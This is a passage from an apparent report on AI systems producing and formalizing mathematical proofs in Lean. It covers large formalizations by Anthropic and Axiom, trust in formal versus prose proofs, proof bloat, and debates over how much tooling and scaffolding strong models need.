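Testing how much the tools contributed is also harder now that the proofs are public. A fair rerun would need a model trained before they appeared and a web search that excludes them. The companies that still have the older models could do this, and even a few runs with Lean or code execution switched off would help show how much those tools mattered.

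### From months of formalization to days

A one-day translation into Lean would have been remarkable a year earlier. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the work was full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a large group of agents wrote in 11 days, and experts accepted it.

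The agents shared a graph of statements. Anthropic explains that each "card" in it held one theorem and, once the system had accepted a proof, that proof as well. Many agents could work at once because one could use a theorem's statement before another had finished proving it. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. By 9 November the company could repeat the job in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast.

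Another company, Axiom Math, announced four large formalizations within days of each other. The largest covers the classification of finite simple groups. No one person had fully understood the theorem's proof, which fills tens of thousands of pages. Axiom reports finding 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, was among the outside experts satisfied with the company's work.

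In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. After he fixed some problems, it ran to more than 500 pages, which few people could check. A formal version, which a computer can check, was finished by 10 November 2026.

Fast translation also makes it harder to distinguish a tool that checks a finished proof from one that helps to find it. An agent that can formalize a long argument in a day can also see which lemma fails and rework it, as AlphaProof Nexus does with much smaller pieces. The order of events is known for local smoothing, but for later results it may be hard to tell from the date of a Lean file what Lean contributed.

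### Trust, length and scaffolding

Formal proofs now let mathematicians believe a result before they understand it. Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof was correct because it supposedly had a Lean version, although he expected to need time to digest it. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's 940-page prose draft of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours, while the Lean proof was certified the next day.

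AI review of prose is also improving, but it is less conclusive, because a preprint could still be wrong even if the reviewing agent finds no mistakes. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, Liu's verification agent OSVerify, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes that the company's own model had missed.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust, because experts had vetted Mathlib's version long before there was a proof. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an added force, also had a Lean proof, but according to Liu, critics disputed whether its formal statement faithfully expressed the problem.

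Many mathematicians still want an explanation of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge said that a prose version had exceeded 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had padded it as a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright.

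Some evidence suggests that AI-written Lean proofs contain a lot of unnecessary material. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a formal proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the saving available from such reuse, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Unnecessary steps don't stop Lean from accepting a proof, so a system that only needs its proofs accepted gains little by removing them.

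Opinions also differ on how much scaffolding a strong model needs. OpenAI's single-prompt results and the success of a simple agent on the integer-sequence conjectures in *OEIS Open* support the view that stronger models need less. But a single prompt can start a long run that uses many tools, so a short prompt doesn't mean the model worked without them.

In a contrasting example from Liu, GPT-6 Astra, with guidance from an expert, could not find a new algebraic proof of a conjecture of Hartshorne's that had already been proved by other means. Pharos, a system built on the same model, found one by itself in 20 hours. Pharos is a redesign of the older system Danus for stronger models, and it adds numerical tools and a shared board of possible routes to a proof. Its developers evidently thought a better model could use more tools. However, the example covers only one problem, and Liu helped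 build Pharos.
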